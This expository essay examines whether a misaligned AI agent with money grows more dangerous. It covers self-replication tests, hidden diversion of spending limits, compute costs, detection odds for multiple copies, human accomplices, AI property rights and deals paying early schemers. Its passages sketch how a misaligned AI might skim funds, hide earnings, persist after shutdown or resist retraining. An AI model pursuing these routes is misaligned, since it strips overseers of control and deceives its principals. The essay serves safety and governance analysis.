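Current agents do not appear unstoppable. Allen and colleagues cite experiments in which existing models made working copies of themselves on the same machine but found it harder to copy themselves to outside computers. The models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they failed to complete the whole process. Identity checks were a particular obstacle.

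Financial rules offer less help against such an agent. US guidance from 2013 treats companies that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. Regulation therefore applies mainly where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money. An agent that earns ether and spends it directly with other agents may never make such an exchange. Allen and colleagues ask who would count as the operator if no human directs the agent's payments, and the law has no clear answer.

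Identity checks by companies that rent out computers could be more effective than checks by banks, because an agent always needs a processor but can operate without dollars if enough sellers take ether. Such checks would work only if most providers made them, since an agent needs to find just one that doesn't.

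## Whether money earned by good work makes a misaligned AI more dangerous

Few agents cover their own costs today, so the concern about a misaligned AI with money looks ahead to one that does its job well. The argument has five steps:

1. Useful work earns an agent wider spending authority.
2. Some of that authority turns into assets or commitments that revocation does not reach.
3. These buy things that a misaligned AI could use, such as computing, labour and influence.
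4. The sums can become large enough to matter before anyone notices.
5. A misaligned AI therefore has reason to work well and accumulate.

The law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein come close to the opposite conclusion in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that AIs able to own property and make contracts would have less reason to fight humans. But they accept more of the five steps than one might expect.

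### Whether good work earns wider limits

Banks raise the credit limits of customers who repay, and employers give reliable staff larger budgets. A principal has the same reason to raise the cap of an agent that has spent well for six months, because a low cap keeps interrupting the work. In Airre and Lijour's budget formula, with β at 0.5, halving the estimated risk per dollar raises the recommended budget by about 59%.

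Wallet companies let users raise their agents' spending caps, but there is little direct evidence on how often users do so after a good record. Anthropic has reported figures on permission to act, rather than to spend. New users of its coding agent let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. This is weak evidence that a good record leads users to give an agent more authority, because people who distrust an agent stop using it and never become experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

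Anthropic, by contrast, began a second phase of its office shop with newer models even though the first phase had lost money. It seems to have granted authority based on what people expected of the next model rather than on what the last one had achieved. A good record may likewise benefit a successor, which need not share its predecessor's aims.

### What revocation leaves behind

Before the principal cancels its card, an agent may use part of its spending limit to buy gift cards or ether, prepay a year of hosting, or pay someone in advance to carry out instructions later. If the agent spends its full limit and 2% goes to such purchases, canceling the card won't recover $4 for each month of spending under a $200 monthly limit, or $400 under a $20,000 limit.

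A careful principal can push that share towards zero by restricting which sellers the AI can pay and keeping the key. Salib and Goldstein point out that the law also currently lets an AI's owner take whatever the AI earns from a bargain, without consequence.

But an owner can take only the earnings they can find, and their legal power to take them gives a misaligned AI a reason to hide them. So this step of the argument holds for principals who watch the total but not the individual purchases, and largely fails for those who approve each seller.

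### Why many different aims favour money

Suppose one AI system aims to prove theorems, another to keep itself running, and a third to get as many people as possible to read its posts. All three could use more computing, and money buys computing. Philosophers call money an instrumentally convergent goal because it is useful for very different ends.

Let V(m) be the value, by the AI's own aims, of the best plan it can afford with m dollars. Anything affordable with m dollars is affordable with more, so V never falls as m rises. That alone does not make money worth pursuing. An AI gains from acquiring a further Δ dollars only if

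V(m + Δ) − V(m) > c + pL,

where c is the cost of getting the money, p is the chance that someone catches the AI, and L is what it would then lose, for example through retraining or shutdown.

For an AI with modest aims, the left side soon falls to almost zero. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a forum essay, similarly argues that payments that bring long-term influence appeal mainly to AIs with ambitious, far-reaching aims. An AI that cares only about its reward on the current task would have little use for savings. The convergence argument therefore applies to many possible misaligned AIs, but not all.

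Marino and Juels argue that evaluators should treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because acquiring it is almost the same as acquiring resources. Some tests of self-replication already check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

Existing tests mostly examine parts of the process separately. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, acknowledges that many ways of persisting require an agent to acquire computing power, and therefore money, but leaves that step out because financial access is too complex to simulate. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave 21 models two ordinary jobs, balancing the load between machines and maintaining a service, and scored how much they overused the resources they had.

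*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) went furthest in testing whether agents can obtain computing power, and its tests involved no purchases. An agent was told to break into a server, extract its login credentials and install a complete copy of the model there. The copy then had to answer requests. With the open models, the agent handed the copying to a second agent, which chose its own method of transferring the files.

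This tests what a model can do when instructed, not what it would do unprompted. Simulated businesses such as Vending-Bench test how well a model can earn money. A more informative experiment would let a model earn money, give it a plausible way to keep some, and record whether it spent any on its own continued operation.

### What the money would rent

The table shows how much computing three sums could rent. They are the $50,000 that Andreessen gave, $1 million, and the $40 million that Truth Terminal's tokens were worth on paper in January 2025. The table assumes that a modern AI processor rents for $3 an hour, but prices vary with the provider and the contract. At $6 an hour, each sum would rent half as much.

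The last column compares each sum with OpenAI's computing bill for 2024, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at about $7 billion. Leading developers spend more now, so the smaller sums would look even smaller against a current bill.

| Sum | Processor-hours | Processors running for a year | Time in which OpenAI spent as much in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | About 16,700 | 1.9 | Less than 4 minutes |
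| $1 million | About 333,000 | 38 | 75 minutes |
| $40 million | About 13.3 million | 1,522 | About 2 days |

None of these sums would let an AI compete with a leading developer. But the largest would pay for a substantial training run. If each processor manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 13.3 million hours come to

13.3 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations,

close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. An AI would have little reason to repeat that work, though, since it could download better models for nothing.

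Running a model is much cheaper than training one. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* ran each open model on a machine with four processors. At the assumed price, $50,000 would rent such a machine for 174 days, $1 million would rent nine for a year, and $40 million would rent 380 for a year. So even the smallest sum could keep a copy of an agent running for months after its principal switched off the original.

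Whether anyone would notice in time depends on how the agent collects the money. OpenAI took 91 days to discover that a model had spent a stranger's test ether. An agent that diverted 5% of a $500 daily limit, or $25 a day, would collect $2,275 in that time. Collecting $50,000 over the same period would take 22 copies of the agent, $1 million would take 440, and $40 million would take about 17,600.

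Using more copies makes discovery more likely. If each copy has a 1% chance of being caught during the 91 days, and one discovery exposes all of them, the chance that nobody notices is 0.99ⁿ for n copies. That is 80% for 22 copies, 1.2% for 440, and practically zero for 17,600. But the copies might all use one method that the principal's software cannot detect. Their risks would then not be independent, and a large scheme could survive.

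Strangers sent Truth Terminal its $40 million in tokens publicly, so the money did not depend on secrecy. Diverted sums would more plausibly be around $50,000, which matters more for keeping an agent running than for more ambitious plans.

### Working well and waiting

Good conduct under a low spending cap is weak evidence of an agent's aims. Suppose a principal thinks an agent has a 1% chance of being misaligned. Suppose also that 95% of misaligned agents and 99% of reliable ones would get through six months without a bad payment. After a clean six months, the chance of misalignment falls only to 0.96%. Raising the cap tenfold at that point would expose ten times as much money to almost the same risk.

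Waiting is also risky for the agent. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* points out that an AI that hides its misalignment but is too weak to take over should expect more capable successors to replace it. It could keep much influence only if a successor gained power and was willing to further its goals. Savings are of little use to a model that no longer runs anywhere, unless another system or a person carries out its wishes.

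That would push a misaligned AI towards spending early, perhaps on hosting a copy of itself, which requires access to its own weights. It also limits how long the AI could quietly accumulate money. Meanwhile, the principal gets useful work and has time to inspect the agent. Waiting therefore favours the AI only if its hidden money grows faster than the principal's ability to find it.

### Records, theft and accomplices

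Spending leaves records, which makes large purchases especially hard to hide. If an agent rents $1 million of processors, the company renting them out can ask who the customer is, and a public ledger records any payment in tokens.

A record helps only if someone compares the purchase with the task. Suppose the consultancy's agent needs a processor for one hour and rents it for two. The invoice comes from an approved provider for an ordinary amount. Only a log of what the processor computed in the second hour would show a problem, and few customers would check it.

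Another objection is that an AI able to break into computers does not need a budget, because it can steal computing, as the agent in the hacking test above tried to do. But the owners of hacked machines have a strong reason to look for intruders, whereas a cloud provider rarely investigates a customer who pays on time. An agent caught stealing would also lose its reputation for good work. Paying for computing is therefore the better choice for an AI unless it no longer cares about attracting attention or is very confident that it can hide.

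How dangerous a misaligned AI is may depend more on the people who help it than on how much money it has. Qu and colleagues note that agents have difficulty using ordinary banks because they have no legal identity as natural persons. A human helper can open the account, pass the identity check and sign the lease. The AI may not even need to pay for help. Traders, for example, put millions of dollars of their own money into tokens that Truth Terminal's posts promoted.

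Money still lets an AI hire people who do not share its aims. A million dollars would pay ten people $100,000 each for a year, and some might never learn that they worked for an AI. But each extra person could also talk to a journalist or the police.

If these objections are right, money is most dangerous in the hands of a moderately capable AI, one that can plan over months but could not break into data centres unnoticed. A weaker system would waste the money. Salib and Goldstein observe that a more capable one could gain power without any rights, by persuading people, making promises or copying itself across the internet. Spending controls would do little to contain such a system.

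### Property rights as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein start from a bleak picture of the present. A company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at any time. If the AI's aims differ from the company's, it expects this and has reason to resist, which gives humans a reason to act first. They model the conflict as a game, with made-up payoffs that show only the structure:

| | The AI attacks | The AI does not attack |
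|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 and holding back yields nothing. If the other side holds back, attacking yields 5,000 and holding back yields 3,000. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, a third of what peace would have given them. Threatening the AI with legal penalties adds little deterrence, since it already expects to be shut down.

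A right not to be shut down does not reliably help either. It gives the AI something only by taking it from humans, who would be tempted to withdraw it later, but trade benefits both sides. In the model, each enforceable contract earns each side 3, and they can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 contracts, each side has earned 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought.

For trade to work, the AI must be able to keep what it earns. Salib and Goldstein call contract rights "mostly useless" without property rights, and they add the right to sue for damage. The company that built the AI could then no longer empty the AI's account at will. Their proposed remedy is the kind of grant that the five-step argument warns about.

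*The case for AI property rights*, an essay by Guive Assadi, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Assadi argues that an AI that owned shares, land or bonds would depend on the same legal system as human owners, and would hesitate to seize human property for fear that its own would be taken next. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he contrasts this with Salib and Goldstein's account, in which AIs still want to employ humans, for example to maintain data centres.

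*Against Coercion* (2026) makes the most far-reaching proposal, that AIs should own their weights and the computing power they need to exist, and that nobody should be able to take either away. Such an AI would never need to earn its running costs, and its former principal could not switch it off by closing an account.

### What the trade model assumes

The model's weakest assumption is the number of trades. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and say that adding it would generally just require more trades. That holds only if the discount is tiny. Suppose the AI faces a chance q of replacement after each trade. It can then expect 1/q trades worth 3 each, and the total of 3/q exceeds 5,000 only if q is below 0.06%. At one trade a day, the AI would have to expect about four and a half years in service, much longer than developers usually keep a model.

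Larger gains from each trade would solve this, and the payoffs are only illustrative. But trust is a separate problem. Let V be the total that each side earns from lasting trade, and p the chance that the other side also keeps the peace. Trading is better than attacking if

pV > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), or p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

Each side must be 99.9% sure that the other won't attack when V is 5,001, but only 17% sure when V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even with contracts. They recommend granting rights early, before AIs are dangerous, as a costly signal that humans intend to trade.

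The AI's growing wealth can also give humans a reason to act before its chance of winning a war improves. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40% of the original resources to each side, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than that. If the AI's savings raise its chance of winning to 75%, war becomes worth 60% to the AI and 20% to humans. A peaceful split is still possible, but humans may have to accept much less than before.

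Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights could increase the danger in one situation, where a moderately powerful AI uses its property to become so strong that it no longer fears humans or gains from trading with them. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI gain power, even if the breach had not yet harmed anyone. They would also refuse AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their affairs private.

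They argue that rights would at worst postpone a conflict that would happen anyway. This argument depends on their assumption that, without rights, an AI of moderate power attacks as soon as it can. Redwood Research describes a weaker misaligned AI that mostly does what people ask, because it has no realistic chance of winning and the developer monitors it. If monitoring can keep stronger AIs in that position for several years, humans who let AIs own property would give up some control in return for a peace they already had.

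Another objection, made in the forum post *On owning galaxies*, is that advanced AI would sweep away existing institutions, so nobody should count on present-day property claims. Assadi's argument also has a gap, because governments have often seized one group's property while protecting everyone else's, and AIs could do the same to humans.

A more immediate worry is that rights for AIs would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) attributes this fear to some experts and replies that human rights conflict all the time and that courts resolve the conflicts by balancing them. Courts can already freeze a person's assets before trial without denying that the person owns them, which supports this reply. However, nobody could enforce such a freeze on ether held under a key that only the AI had.

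### Paying AIs to cooperate or disclose

Paying an AI for specific help requires less legal change. Redwood Research proposes deals with early misaligned AIs, meaning those with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. In return for payment, such an AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research, or reveal security holes it knew about. Developers could then be more careful with its stronger successors.

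The payment would be a donation to a foundation, which would reserve it for that AI's interests. The AI and the trustees would decide together how to use it, and could choose anything that was not harmful. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

The AI has to believe that the money will come. If R is the value of the reward, q the chance that the developer pays, p the AI's chance of success if it refuses, and W what success would be worth to it, the AI gains from accepting only if

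qR > pW.

Suppose p is 1% and W is equivalent to $1 billion, so that refusing is worth $10 million. If the AI puts q, the chance that the developer will pay, at 30%, a $50 million offer is worth $15 million and the AI should accept it. If it thinks the developer will probably cancel and puts q at 10%, the same offer is worth $5 million, and the developer would have to promise more than $100 million for the AI to accept.

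Developers have trouble making credible offers to an AI because they control much of what it sees and remembers, as Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* discusses. The AI cannot easily tell a real offer from a test. Developers could build a record of keeping their word by paying small rewards at once for help they can check immediately.

Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests that the developer sign an ordinary contract with a human third party, who promises the AI to use the payment as agreed. Courts already enforce contracts between people and companies, so the AI would have to trust only the person and the courts. If the developer could cancel the contract whenever it liked, the arrangement would give the AI no added assurance.

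Critics see several ways for such deals to go wrong. An AI that had never sabotaged anything might claim to be misaligned to get paid, so Redwood Research proposes paying only if there is proof that the AI was scheming and could help. Some promises, such as never attempting a takeover, are almost impossible to check at the time. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that a company may lack the authority to offer what an AI wants, especially a share of the far future.

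The essay also warns that payments are most likely to help an AI attempt a takeover if it can spend them freely and they give it lasting influence. A small, immediate reward restricted to one purpose would be safer, but an ambitious AI would value it less. The author expects imperfect trust to be easier to overcome than earlier writers thought, and suggests starting with deals that both sides can complete soon.

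The foundation partly solves this problem because the developer gives up the power to cancel a payment, while the trustees keep control over how the money is used. If the trustees spent $1 million on computing for the AI to reflect on its own values, one of the uses Redwood Research mentions, it would rent the same 333,000 processor-hours as $1 million that the AI had hidden. But the trustees could see what the processors were running and refuse to pay for the next hour.
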